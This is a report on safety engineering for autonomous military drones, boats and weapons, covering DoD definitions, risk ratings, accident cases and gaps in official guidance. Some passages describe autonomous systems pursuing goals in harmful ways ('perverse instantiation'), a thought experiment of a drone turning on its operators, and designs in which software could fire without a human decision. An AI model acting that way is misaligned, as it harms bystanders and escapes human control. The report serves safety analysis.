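# Safety of autonomous unmanned military systems: from stated concerns to design requirements

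## Unmanned systems, autonomy and the practice of system safety

An unmanned system consists of a vehicle or device with no operator aboard and the station from which people control it. Armed forces use these systems to scout, clear minefields, dispose of explosives, carry supplies and deliver weapons. Software now performs some of these tasks, including the decisions they involve, without a person approving each step. Engineers try to prevent accidents with these systems through system safety, a discipline the US military applies to all its equipment, crewed or not.

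### What counts as an unmanned system

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), written for the officials and engineers who buy and build unmanned systems, gives the most detailed American definition of the term. Under this definition, an unmanned system is an electro-mechanical system that can exert its own power to perform a mission, that has no human operator aboard, and that its users expect to recover. The system may be mobile or stationary, and it includes the control station. The definition covers unattended munitions and ground sensors but excludes missiles, rockets and artillery.

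One clause of the definition adds "manned systems that can be fully or partially operated in an autonomous mode." The definition joins this clause to the others with "and", so on a literal reading nothing could qualify, because no vehicle both has and lacks an operator aboard. The workable reading is that the clause widens the class to include crewed vehicles with a mode in which software can do some or all of the operating. That makes sense for safety work, since a vehicle with such a mode has the mode's hazards whether or not someone is aboard.

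Under the 2007 clause, the H-60Mx Black Hawk is an unmanned system even when two pilots fly it by hand. The U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026) announced the arrival of the helicopter, which can fly with or without a pilot at the controls. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, funded its autonomy software. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, plans to test how well people can control the helicopter from the ground and how well it flies complex missions on its own.

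The Department of Defense's successor guide, the *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), changed the definition. The new definition covers a system with the parts it needs "to operate partially or fully independent of human command and control" within specified constraints. It drops the requirement that no human operator be aboard, the exclusion of missiles, and the expectation that the system will be recovered. Read literally, it includes much that the old one excluded, and it fits less well with a drone that a pilot steers by radio from takeoff to landing. Both definitions include machines that can run some of their operations without a person.

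### Autonomy as a property of functions

A vehicle described as autonomous usually does some things by itself and others only on command. A patrol drone might hold its altitude without help, follow its route while an operator watches, and release a weapon only after the operator consents. The term "autonomous function" is therefore more exact than "autonomous vehicle". It means a task that the machine performs, including its decisions, without a person approving each step. In its 2007 glossary, the Department of Defense already allowed levels of autonomy to apply to tasks smaller than a mission.

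The Department of Defense wrote in a 2021 guide that "No UxS [unmanned system] is fully autonomous." Such a system can only perform autonomous functions during a mission. The guide's glossary does define "fully autonomous", but as a mode of operation for a specified task, so a vehicle can be in that mode for one task and wait for orders on the next.

The department sorts human involvement into three arrangements, and engineers choose among them function by function.

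In a semi-autonomous arrangement, with a "human in the loop", a person approves the important decisions before the machine acts on them. For example, software may classify what a weapon system's sensors detect and recommend targets, while the operator makes the final choice. The department also counts a person as in the loop if they approved a set of targets in advance, even some time before the shot.

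In a supervised arrangement, with a "human on the loop", the machine acts on its own, but a person can stop it. For example, if another aircraft enters the area where a drone is flying a fixed pattern, the operator aborts the pattern and sends the drone to a different waypoint. This protects the other aircraft only if the operator notices it in time and the abort command reaches the drone.

In an autonomous arrangement, the human is "outside the loop" and the machine can complete the task without human help. The department's example is an unmanned ground vehicle that lost its command signal and drove itself to an exit point at reduced speed, with a rear obstacle avoidance system, although someone had chosen the exit point beforehand.

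How much a machine may do without permission is separate from how sophisticated its software is. For example, a simple timer can apply the brakes without approval, while a complex image classifier may only be allowed to make suggestions. The Department of Defense treats these as two scales and expects a function to become harder to verify as it moves up either one. A separate department directive also governs what autonomy weapons may have.

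### How system safety works

The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* page describes a discipline that identifies hazards, then eliminates them or, where that is impossible, reduces the risk. The department's *System Safety* (2012), the standard known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out the method. GlobalSpec's catalog entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists an amended version from September 2023 as current. The standard may change again. Slides from 2024 in the conference archive of NDIA, a defense-industry association, list a working group's options, which included revising the standard, adopting non-government ones and canceling it.

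The standard defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to harm, and a mishap as the harmful event itself. For example, it is a hazard if an unmanned ground vehicle keeps driving after it loses its radio link, and a mishap if the vehicle then runs over a soldier. Harm includes injury, death, and damage to equipment, property or the environment. Harm to people counts only if it is unintentional. This matters for weapons, because the Department of Defense treats an armed weapon as unsafe before deployment but safe when engaging a target, "except to the enemy".

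Engineers rate each possible mishap for severity and probability, which together make up its risk. A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. A negligible mishap costs less than $100,000 and causes no one to miss a day of work. Probability ratings run from frequent to improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. The Department of Defense combines the ratings as follows.

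| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose the runaway vehicle could kill someone, and engineers expect this to happen at some point in the vehicle's life. The severity is catastrophic and the probability is occasional, so the risk is high. Better brakes might make the probability remote and lower the risk to serious. Making the mishap even less likely can lower the risk to medium, but no further. The standard has a sixth probability level, "eliminated", for hazards that have been removed altogether, which training and warnings cannot achieve.

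The probability column is the weak point for new technology. The standard gives preference to measured failure rates but allows verbal descriptions such as "unlikely, but possible" where no rates exist. A new autonomous function has no failure data from the field, so its first probability rating will often rest on judgment.

Some risk usually remains after engineers add protections. An earlier edition of the standard used the term "residual mishap risk" for the risk left after designers had applied or exhausted every mitigation technique. The 2012 edition dropped the term. According to slides archived by NDIA, the department had changed its policy in March 2007 to require an official to accept the risk before any people, equipment or the environment were exposed to it. A prototype on a test range exposes people to risk long before designers have finished reducing it, so the decision to accept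 the risk cannot wait until they finish. Under the current standard, engineers track the initial risk, the target risk, and the risk of each particular event, such as a test or a first deployment.

### The order of preference

The Department of Defense ranks ways to reduce risk from most to least effective, and a team should use a lower-ranked option only when the better ones are not feasible. The runaway vehicle can illustrate each level.

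The best option is to choose a design without the hazard. Engineers could power the vehicle through its control cable, so that cutting the cable also stops the motor, though the cable would limit the vehicle's range. The second option is to change the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, perhaps with a lighter vehicle and a lower top speed. The third is to add engineered features that interrupt the chain of events, such as a timer that applies the brakes when the radio signal is lost. The fourth is to add warning devices, such as a siren on the vehicle or an alarm at the control station. The last is to use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment, including an instruction to stay thirty meters away. The standard advises against relying on this last group alone where a mishap could be catastrophic or critical.

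This ranking helps explain why removing the crew matters. The Department of Defense observed in 2007 that in a manned system a human operator may be the one who finally averts a mishap. A driver who sees a soldier step into the road will brake, even if no designer foresaw that situation. The driver's contribution falls under training and procedure, the lowest level of the ranking, but it covers a very wide range of cases. Without a driver, the higher levels have to cover those cases. In 2021 the Department drew the same conclusion and asked for redundant protection against failures that an operator would have prevented in a manned system.

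### Who does what

The program manager is the government official responsible for developing, producing and sustaining the system within its budget and schedule. The manager and the contractor must together document how the program will manage hazards. Safety engineers find the hazards, rate them, propose ways to reduce the risk, and keep a running record of each hazard in a tracking system. Testers plan the trials and work with the safety engineers to derive measurable criteria from the requirements.

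The operator is the person who controls the system while it is in use. The Department of Defense uses that word only for humans, because it has a broader term, "control entity", for the person or software authorized to control the system at a given moment. A human keeps command and can hand control to software and take it back.

The risk acceptance authority is the official who decides whether to go ahead despite the risk that remains. Under Pentagon acquisition policy, the program manager accepts low and medium risks, and more senior officials accept serious and high ones. The Department of Defense standard requires a representative of the future users to agree formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Each military service has its own safety bodies, such as the Army Weapon System Safety Review Board.

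### From concern to verification

Ideally, safety work on an unmanned system turns a concern into something a tester can check, in four steps: concern, precept, design requirement and verification. Loss of the radio link shows how the steps connect.

A concern is something that could go wrong. The Department of Defense's 2021 list of concerns includes "loss of necessary and intended communications" with the unmanned system. A precept turns the concern into a general objective, meant to influence a design without dictating the solution. In this case, the precept is that the system should move to a safe state chosen in advance after a safety-significant failure, including an unexpected loss of the communications link.

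A precept leaves much of the design open, as one of the department's examples shows. When the steering cable on an unmanned boat snapped, the boat went into its preset safe state, which was to spin until it ran out of gas. This satisfied the precept, but the department notes that a different design could have included a remote shut-off switch.

A design requirement closes such gaps with a binding statement. The Department of Defense comes close to one when it advises that the system should revert to a safe state after losing communication for "a predefined time duration", and that the operator's display should report the loss immediately. It leaves the duration and the safe state to the program. For a ground vehicle, a finished requirement might say that after two seconds without a valid message the vehicle shall brake to a stop within five meters on dry, level ground. (The figures are only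 illustrative.)

Verification checks whether the system meets the requirement. Testers could repeatedly cut the link at top speed and measure the delay and the stopping distance. The standard also accepts analysis, demonstration and inspection as evidence. If testers had only the precept, they would have nothing to measure, because it specifies no time or distance.

Many concerns about autonomy in the public guidance never get past the second step. One concern on the 2021 list is that a system will behave badly because real missions differ from its training data. Another is that it will carry out a legitimate order illegally or unethically. Under a precept on targeting, designers should "minimize the potential" for firing on a friendly or unintended target, but the precept doesn't specify an acceptable level. Verification is also harder because, as the Department of Defense concedes, a function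 learned from experience may have no software specification to verify. The department leaves the third step to each program office, which it asks to derive requirements from the precepts and write them into contracts and specifications.

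## How autonomy leads to accidents

Some accidents with unmanned systems have little to do with autonomy. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) describes one in which a Reaper, a large drone that a crew flies by radio, lost power. The crew steered it for nearly ten minutes before a forced landing. Crewed aircraft lose power too, and the Reaper's crew did roughly what pilots in a cockpit would have done.

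One way to distinguish an accident caused by autonomy from an ordinary vehicle fault is to ask whether it would still have happened with a competent person at the controls throughout and a good radio link. If so, it is an ordinary fault. In many real cases, an ordinary fault, such as a dropped link or a mistaken command, starts the chain of events, and an autonomous function carries it further than a person would have.

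Such cases show how accidents happen but give little evidence of how often they happen. When Reuters documented failures of drones made by the defense company Anduril, a spokesperson called them "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. Outsiders can't check that claim without a full count of tests and failures.

### No one aboard to step in

On a vehicle without a crew, a fault that a crew would have corrected quickly continues until something physical stops the vehicle or someone elsewhere notices. In a hypothetical example the Department of Defense gave in 2007, a weapon reaches a target that is no longer hostile, when a human could have recognized the change and held fire. The control station might show nothing wrong, because the system would be carrying out its last valid order.

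A less serious case involved the MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter that must lock on to an automatic recovery system before it can land on a ship at sea. Naval Air Systems Command's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps* describes a Fire Scout that could not get this lock when it returned from a surveillance flight to the frigate USS Simpson. Its operators made several approaches and tried to find the fault, then moved the helicopter a safe distance from the ship and ditched it in the sea. A pilot aboard might have landed by eye, but the operators could give up the aircraft without risking a life. The failed lock and the deliberate ditching are established, but the Navy was still investigating the mishap when it published this account.

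When a vehicle has no one aboard, people nearby may have the last chance to prevent an accident. In November 2013 a drone crashed into the cruiser USS Chancellorsville off Southern California, breaching the hull, causing $30 million in damage and slightly injuring two sailors. Claims Journal (2014) reported that the Navy blamed a malfunctioning control system and human error. The Navy recommended administrative action against the ship's captain and three crew members for not doing enough to stop the drone, and it also found that a control tower ashore had reacted slowly. An ordinary control system fault led to a collision because nobody was aboard to turn the drone away and the people who might have stopped it acted too late.

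Removing the crew can also shift a hazard to whoever recovers the machine. The Department of Defense described a vehicle that explores an unknown area, picks up chemical, biological or radiological contamination, and then exposes the people who retrieve it. The risk would be the same if a person had steered the vehicle remotely the whole way.

### A lost link, or the wrong person in control

Losing radio contact is an ordinary problem of remote control, but the machine's response is a matter of autonomy because only its preset behavior is then steering it. A pilot aboard an aircraft can still look out of the window and fly home after losing the radio.

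On August 2, 2010, the Navy was testing a Fire Scout unmanned helicopter on a preprogrammed route near the Patuxent River naval air station in Maryland. FlightGlobal reported that operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after takeoff. It was programmed to return to base if it lost contact, but it veered northwest, away from the base. It flew 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman said it was about 40 miles from the city, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The operators regained control after switching to another ground station.

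In the meantime, senior officers had to consider shooting the helicopter down. Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who oversaw the air defense of the United States and Canada, described the alternative as letting it "run out of gas and hopefully crash in a farmer's field" (AFP, *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter*, 2010).

The Navy said it found a software anomaly that allowed the helicopter to depart from its programmed behavior. *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (The Register, 2010) reported that an "unfortunate user action" also contributed, so it is less certain how much the software was to blame. The helicopter's own radio was probably working, since a second station could reach the aircraft. This kind of fault is hard to detect from the control station because a dead link looks the same whether the aircraft is flying home as planned or heading for a capital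 city. Operators need radar or some other outside view to tell the difference.

A preset return also assumes that the drone has somewhere to return to. A US Navy carrier strike group first deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel in October 2026. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raised the question of what drones should do if the ship controlling them is lost. All the drones under its control would then lose their link permanently and at the same time, along with their home base.

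An intruder can also take control of a vehicle by sending commands that its software accepts as genuine, or a false position signal that leads it off course. A driver aboard would notice the vehicle leaving its route and take the wheel. Operators at a control station might mistake the intrusion for a lost link, or for normal operation if the intruder can also falsify the data they receive.

Software that checks only whether a command is valid will carry out a command that an authorized person sent by accident. Such a mistake seems to have capsized a Navy support boat in 2025.

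### A wrong picture of the system's own state

On June 23, 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned boat out of a California harbor for a Navy test. The unmanned boat suddenly accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* that a preliminary investigation pointed to "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had produced the command.

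*The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (Isegoria, 2026) quotes a passage from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* that tells more of the story. The unmanned boats left the harbor with their engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off. The mode was to stay off until they were well out to sea, but an operator on the dock accidentally sent one boat a message that disabled the mode's safety lock. The mode came on while the boat was still tied to its towboat. The unmanned boat sped up and slowed down, crossing back and forth in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. The unmanned boat then turned around and came back at speed. The captain of another towboat steered between it and the man in the water, and a third boat pulled him out. The incident took about three minutes.

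The people involved were wrong about which mode the boat was in. The operator had not meant to release the lock, and the towboat captain had good reason to think the engine was in neutral. The mode was probably hard to see, since engineers later changed the boats to display it prominently. A helmsman aboard could have cut the throttle, but the towboat captain had no way to take control.

Accounts differ on how far the software was at fault. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the cause was a combination of human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and the external autonomy software. L3Harris, the defense contractor that made the autonomy software, defended its product and said that the operator was not its employee. Manson's account doesn't explain how the autonomy mode came on. Disabling a lock should only make it possible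 to turn the mode on, and she writes that it "had somehow turned on". The accidental message from the dock is fairly well supported, but it may not be the whole cause. If one wrong message can start the engine of a boat under tow, the design is at fault as well as the operator.

Software's estimate of the vehicle's condition can also be wrong. The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force to fly alongside crewed fighters. One crashed shortly after takeoff on April 6, 2026, injuring no one. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traced the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said the autopilot was a new, high-performance design.

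An autopilot needs these figures to calculate how far to move the control surfaces. If the real center of gravity is further back than the value set in the software, for example, the same movement will swing the nose further than intended. The error may first show just after takeoff, when the aircraft responds too strongly or too weakly and has little height in which to recover.

This crash resembles one caused by an ordinary fault. A crewed jet can depend just as heavily on a flight computer, and a pilot who felt something wrong might only have had time to eject. The manufacturer provided the explanation, although the Air Force took part in the review. Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the service's decision to accept more risk in testing and less in operations. That approach makes sense for a fault that appears minutes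 into a test flight, but it helps less with faults that appear only in conditions the test range does not have.

### Perception outside familiar conditions

Software that recognizes objects usually learns from examples. Engineers adjust it until it labels most of the examples correctly, but this doesn't determine how it will label an object unlike any of them. Many classifiers must assign every object to one of the groups they were trained on, so one trained only on tanks, trucks and cars will label a combine harvester as one of these, possibly with a high confidence score. A gunner who had never seen a harvester would at least know that it was unfamiliar, and could wait or look again. The operator of an unmanned vehicle may see only the word "tank" on a screen. If nobody checks the labels, the error will go unnoticed until the machine acts on it.

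An opponent can create such conditions on purpose. *Drones built to look like birds evaded detection* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that the disguise worked at an Air Force exercise. Software that has learned to ignore birds could miss such a drone and give no warning.

The best-documented combat case predates modern machine learning and involves a crewed system. Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defense system, and its crews supervise software that tracks and classifies objects in the sky. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired on nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, shooting down both aircraft and killing three aviators. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that the system had misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy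 F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

Patriot was a poor match for the conditions of this war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, described Patriot's largely automatic operation as suited to heavy missile attacks. In the war's 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so many more friendly flights than missiles, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If it wrongly labeled one friendly flight in 5,000 as a missile, it would report about eight false missiles over 41,000 flights, almost as many as the nine real ones.

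A separate safeguard should have caught such errors. Military aircraft carry equipment that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. The Defense Science Board found that the version in use performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The Army knew about this too. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that the share of aircraft positively identified in past exercises and tests "remains too low".

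The misclassifications are established, but the Board wrote that the available data were often insufficient to determine their exact causes.

### Goals that fit the wrong situation

An autonomous function pursues the goal its designers specified, which may differ from what they wanted. Suppose a supply vehicle's goal is to reach a depot as quickly as possible. The shortest route may run through a camp, and the goal includes no penalty for driving over the tents. A human driver with the same order would go around without being told. The Department of Defense calls this hazard "perverse instantiation", in which a system causes unintended harm to complete its mission. The fault can be hard to notice because the machine may still score well on the measure its designers chose.

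The best-known story of this kind, about a drone that turned on humans, was a thought experiment, as Demarest (2023) reported in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*. A US Air Force official described it in remarks that spread widely online in 2023.

The capsizing in California is a smaller but real example. In the account Isegoria quotes, the boat's autonomy mode required it to stay 80 meters away from all other objects. In open water this rule prevents collisions. A boat under tow, presumably on a much shorter line, cannot satisfy the rule, and if it tries to, it will drag the towboat along. The rule could have been working as its designers intended. But it does not explain why the boat turned back toward the capsized towboat, since a boat following the rule should have stayed away. Manson writes that the reasons it turned back remain unclear.

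### Machines reacting to one another

Two machines that are each safe alone can be dangerous together. For example, two drones may meet head-on, each programmed to dodge toward the side with more room. Both may move to the same side, recalculate and move again, faster than their operators can follow. Two pilots would probably break the pattern, because one would hold course or use the radio. If the drones collided, investigators would see from each drone's records that it had followed its rules, and they would find the fault only by comparing the two sets of records.

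In July 2025, weeks after the capsizing, two unmanned boats from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea, collided in another Navy test off California. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. One boat had stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, the other hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) also describes the footage, with one boat adrift and the other approaching at high speed.

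The videos show what happened, but the explanation comes from the same anonymous source who told Reuters what caused the capsizing. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. Two people told Reuters that the Pentagon had since paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, but the pause does not prove that the company's software caused the crash. L3Harris said that it stood behind the product's safety. On the known facts, the collision looks more like one machine failing to react to an obstacle than two machines reacting to each other. A helmsman who saw the stationary boat would have steered around it.

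Sensors can also interfere with one another. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, MIT professor Theodore Postol proposed such an explanation for the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. Postol suggested that when two similar radars track the same aircraft in the same operating mode, one may pick up an echo of the other's pulse and process it as its own.

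The result is a ghost target at the wrong distance. The error in distance is (c × dt + dR)/2, where c is the speed of light, dt is the time between the two pulses, and dR is the difference in the lengths of their paths. If the paths are equally long and the pulses are one ten-thousandth of a second apart, the ghost appears 15 kilometers from the real aircraft. If the interval keeps changing, the ghost seems to move, and software might classify it as a missile.

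Postol presented this as a guess, and it remains one. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not mention ghost targets. Hawley describes real aircraft being misclassified, which can happen without interference between radars. The Board did find that American air defense systems were far from able to match up tracks from different sensors. That would make ghost targets harder to weed out, but it is not evidence that there were any.

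### Supervisors with too little time or too much trust

A human supervisor can catch many of these faults if they have enough time, independent information and a willingness to doubt the machine. Patriot crews in 2003 had too little of all three.

Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of six to seven minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and three to four minutes for another. The crew had less time than that, because the radar had to detect the missile first. According to the slides, failing to fire at a real missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. Assuming 1,000 deaths against 10, a crew trying only to minimize deaths should fire even if there is just a 1% chance that the target is a missile, so crews that fired when in doubt were not necessarily careless.

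John Hawley, a psychologist who had first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, studied the human role in the shootdowns. An Army general had asked for the study because he was worried about what he called the operators' "absolute trust in automation". In 2004 Hawley's team read documents from the official inquiries, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. He found that the organization emphasized "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Crews had practiced fixed drills more than judgment, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

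Hawley called the result automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on automation that makes people monitor it less closely and accept what it recommends. He placed much of the blame on decisions made years earlier, when designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, with little attention to whether people could do it. Automation bias is hard to see from outside because a crew that agrees with the software after careful thought looks the same as one that agrees out of habit.

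This study makes a good case that the crews trusted the system too much. But because it examines two accidents after the fact and isn't an experiment, it can't show how many errors a more skeptical crew would have caught. The crews' trust also had some basis, since an operator who agreed with every decision to fire would have been right nine times out of eleven.

The Army and the Defense Science Board both proposed more human control. According to Government Executive, the Army briefing recommended that crews operate the system manually and that the Army avoid "autonomous fire units", which in context probably means batteries cut off from their headquarters, not batteries whose software decides when to fire. The Defense Science Board noted that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield and called for more operator involvement. But it also expected future conflicts to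 be more demanding, with missiles and aircraft arriving at the same time. Operators would then have to make more decisions, with less time for each. In a 2017 article for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Hawley wrote that the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to resolve.

People also shoot down friendly aircraft without automation. On March 2, 2026, during the war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, whose six aviators all survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, a crewed jet, of firing on them. US Central Command had blamed Kuwaiti air defenses without saying whether the shots came from the ground or the air, and the incident was still under investigation. If the suspicion is right, having a pilot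 at the controls did not prevent the mistake.

A supervisor who watches several vehicles has even less time. If each vehicle needs, say, 20 seconds of attention every two minutes, six vehicles fill an operator's time completely. In practice the limit is lower, because problems do not arrive at even intervals. If two boats need help at once, one waits 20 seconds, and at 30 knots it travels about 300 meters in that time. A jammed radio channel or a faulty update could affect all six vehicles together, so the workload would be greatest when they most needed a supervisor. An average workload measured on a quiet day would not show this peak.

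### Behavior that changes after testing

Testers examine one version of a system under one set of conditions, and either can change afterward. A function that keeps learning in the field may drift from the behavior they approved. For example, a guard vehicle might learn from its operator's corrections to ignore movement near a busy gate. After some months, it might also ignore movement there at night, when the gate is closed. A human guard would know why daytime traffic is harmless and would stay alert after dark. The vehicle would report no fault because it would register the change as a drop in false alarms, and its operator might notice only that there were fewer alarms.

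Upgrades and new uses can also change a system that does not learn. Patriot entered service in the early 1980s as a defense mainly against aircraft. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used it mostly against ballistic missiles. Over 25 years, according to Hawley, the crews' role gradually shifted from operating the system by hand to supervising its automatic functions. Training, procedures and the choice of personnel did not keep up. A check of any single upgrade might have found only a small change in the crew's job.

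A series of Army operational tests before the 2003 war showed that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft as missiles. Hawley found that later upgrades did not fully fix this problem and that operator training did not cover it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had also encouraged crews to trust the system, and they went to war believing that it would not mistake an aircraft for a missile.

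Repairing a fault changes the system again. General Atomics corrected the YFQ-42A's software before the jet resumed flying in May 2026, so the flights before the crash are weaker evidence about the current autopilot.

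## What the official guidance says and where it stops

Several of these accidents happened after the Department of Defense had documented the hazard involved. In June 2007 it listed loss of communications, mistaken target identification and vehicles in an unknown state among its typical safety concerns for unmanned systems, three years before the Fire Scout helicopter flew toward Washington.

The three main American documents for a program manager facing such hazards are a 2007 guide for unmanned systems, its 2021 replacement, and MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard for all military equipment. The guides are only advice, but a contract can make the standard binding.

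### The 2007 guide

In about 2003, Pentagon acquisition officials asked for common safety guidance for all military robots, according to *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems* (2015) by Michael Demmick of the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the Navy's weapons safety office. Six working groups with members from the armed services, NASA, industry and universities drafted the guidance, and the Department of Defense published it in 2007 with 30 precepts.

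Six of the precepts are programmatic and concern how the program office runs its safety work. Five are operational, such as the precept that people should treat an unmanned system as unsafe until they can verify that it is in a safe state. The other 19 concern design, such as the requirement that the system respond only to valid commands from an authorized source.

None of the 30 precepts contains the word "autonomy" or "autonomous". The Department of Defense marked 22 of them as also applying to crewed systems. Of the remaining eight, one covers how programs report on their use of the precepts. The other seven cover what a remote operator can know and command, what the system does after a serious failure, and how people recover it safely. All of these problems arise even with a vehicle that a person steers by radio from start to finish.

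The explanatory chapters mention autonomy, but the department mostly left the problem to each program. One item on a list of things a program must address is to "Define what 'Positive Control' means for higher levels of autonomy." The glossary defines positive control as a sequence of seven steps. Someone issues a valid command. The system receives it, acknowledges it, verifies it, checks the sender's authority and carries it out, and the sender is then notified that this has happened. These steps make a usable checklist for an order to stop the engine, but they don't help with a patrol vehicle that decides by itself to leave the road, because the sequence never starts if nobody issues a command.

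The same list leaves each program to decide how many vehicles one operator can safely control. Elsewhere in the guide, the department wrote that no quantifiable data existed on this. An office buying one type of vehicle was unlikely to produce data that the whole department lacked, and two offices could easily choose different numbers for similar jobs.

The guide's precept on firing weapons is specific enough to test. It requires at least two independent and unique messages in the right order, each resulting from a separate action by the "authorized entity". This is the guide's term for whoever or whatever has control. A tester could send one message, or two in the wrong order, and check that nothing fires. The precept continues: "Both messages should not originate within the UMS launching platform." This could mean that neither message may come from the vehicle, or only that at least one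 must come from elsewhere. On either reading, software aboard the vehicle should not be able to fire a weapon alone. But the rule does not guarantee a human decision, because an authorized entity could be software, and software at a ground station could in principle send both messages.

### What existing policy already covered

The Department of Defense also compared the 30 precepts with policy at the time. The study included interviews and a review of more than 115 documents, among them policies, instructions, standards and best-practice guides. The department sorted the precepts as follows.

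| Coverage in department policy | Coverage in the services' own policies | Number of precepts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1 |
| Complete | Partial | 3 |
| Partial | Partial | 4 |
| None | Partial | 9 |
| None | None | 12 |
| Not compared | Not compared | 1 |

The 12 precepts with no coverage include some of the guide's most basic rules. For example, a system must obey only valid commands, someone must be able to abort its operations, and the system must not fire without a command. Eight of the 12 also apply to crewed systems. One likely reason they are missing is that nobody had needed to write them down. A pilot can break off an attack even if no policy requires an abort function, but a drone can do so only if an engineer has built one.

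These counts are approximate because the study's grading was uneven. Reviewers noted whether each policy passage stated a precept, stated part of it or only implied it. They counted the precept on complying with current safety standards as completely covered by department policy, although the one department passage they listed only implied it. They counted the precept on reporting deviations as absent from policy, although two department passages implied it. One of the two is in the Defense Acquisition Guidebook, so the reviewers may have discounted it as advice.

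An appendix to the department's 2007 guide lists the existing policy for each precept, but the appendices to its 2021 guide have no such entries. Readers therefore cannot tell from the guides how many of the 12 precepts have since entered policy.

### The six critical gaps of 2015

By 2015 the Pentagon was paying for a review of its own guide, with participants from the Navy, Army and Air Force. The reviewers classed its shortcomings as critical, substantial or administrative, and Demmick presented six that they considered critical.

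The first concerned definitions. The guide's definition of an unmanned system had diverged from policy, and the guide did not define eight terms that the reviewers thought it should, including "autonomous function", "human control" and "human judgment".

The reviewers found that the guidance allowed autonomous systems to take over any function and did not ensure human involvement at any level. This was because its precepts gave powers to an "authorized entity", which could be software.

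The guidance also did not cover switchable autonomy, the ability to turn autonomous behaviors on or off after a system is in service, without reprogramming it. The department calls this flexible autonomy. Commanders could use it to disable a function that had caused problems. But each change also creates a new configuration, which testers may never have examined.

The reviewers also found that the guidance has too little on fail-safe behavior. An operator who notices something odd usually reacts, and an autonomous system needs some way to do the same. One of their examples was a system whose first reaction does not solve the problem. Demmick illustrated this with the midair collision at Überlingen, where two aircraft both descended to avoid each other.

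The guide offered no verification methods beyond the existing levels of rigor, which set how much analysis and testing software must receive. The 2007 precepts assumed that a programmer had determined every software transition in advance, and the guide did not explain how to analyze the safety of any other software, including artificial intelligence.

The people who listed these gaps were responsible for improving the guide, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults. A year later, *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems* (Demmick, 2016) repeated the six gaps and presented a plan to write new precepts for them.

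A draft with 37 precepts existed by 2018. *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Demmick and Fornoff, 2018) has a check mark beside the statement that the team had filled critical gaps in AI, autonomy and verification. But another slide lists all six gaps under the words "no meaningful safety guidance or policy in place" and describes methods for reducing AI risk as "at best immature". These descriptions may cover only what existed outside the draft, but they leave some doubt about how completely the draft filled the gaps.

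### What the 2021 guide did about them

The finished guide is dated August 2021, and the Department of Defense announced its release on January 25, 2022, in *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2022). The guide has 36 precepts: nine programmatic (PSP), 12 operational (OSP) and 15 on design (DSP). Each precept is a single sentence. Most of the practical detail is in three appendices, which give each precept a scope, a rationale and usually some examples and points to consider.

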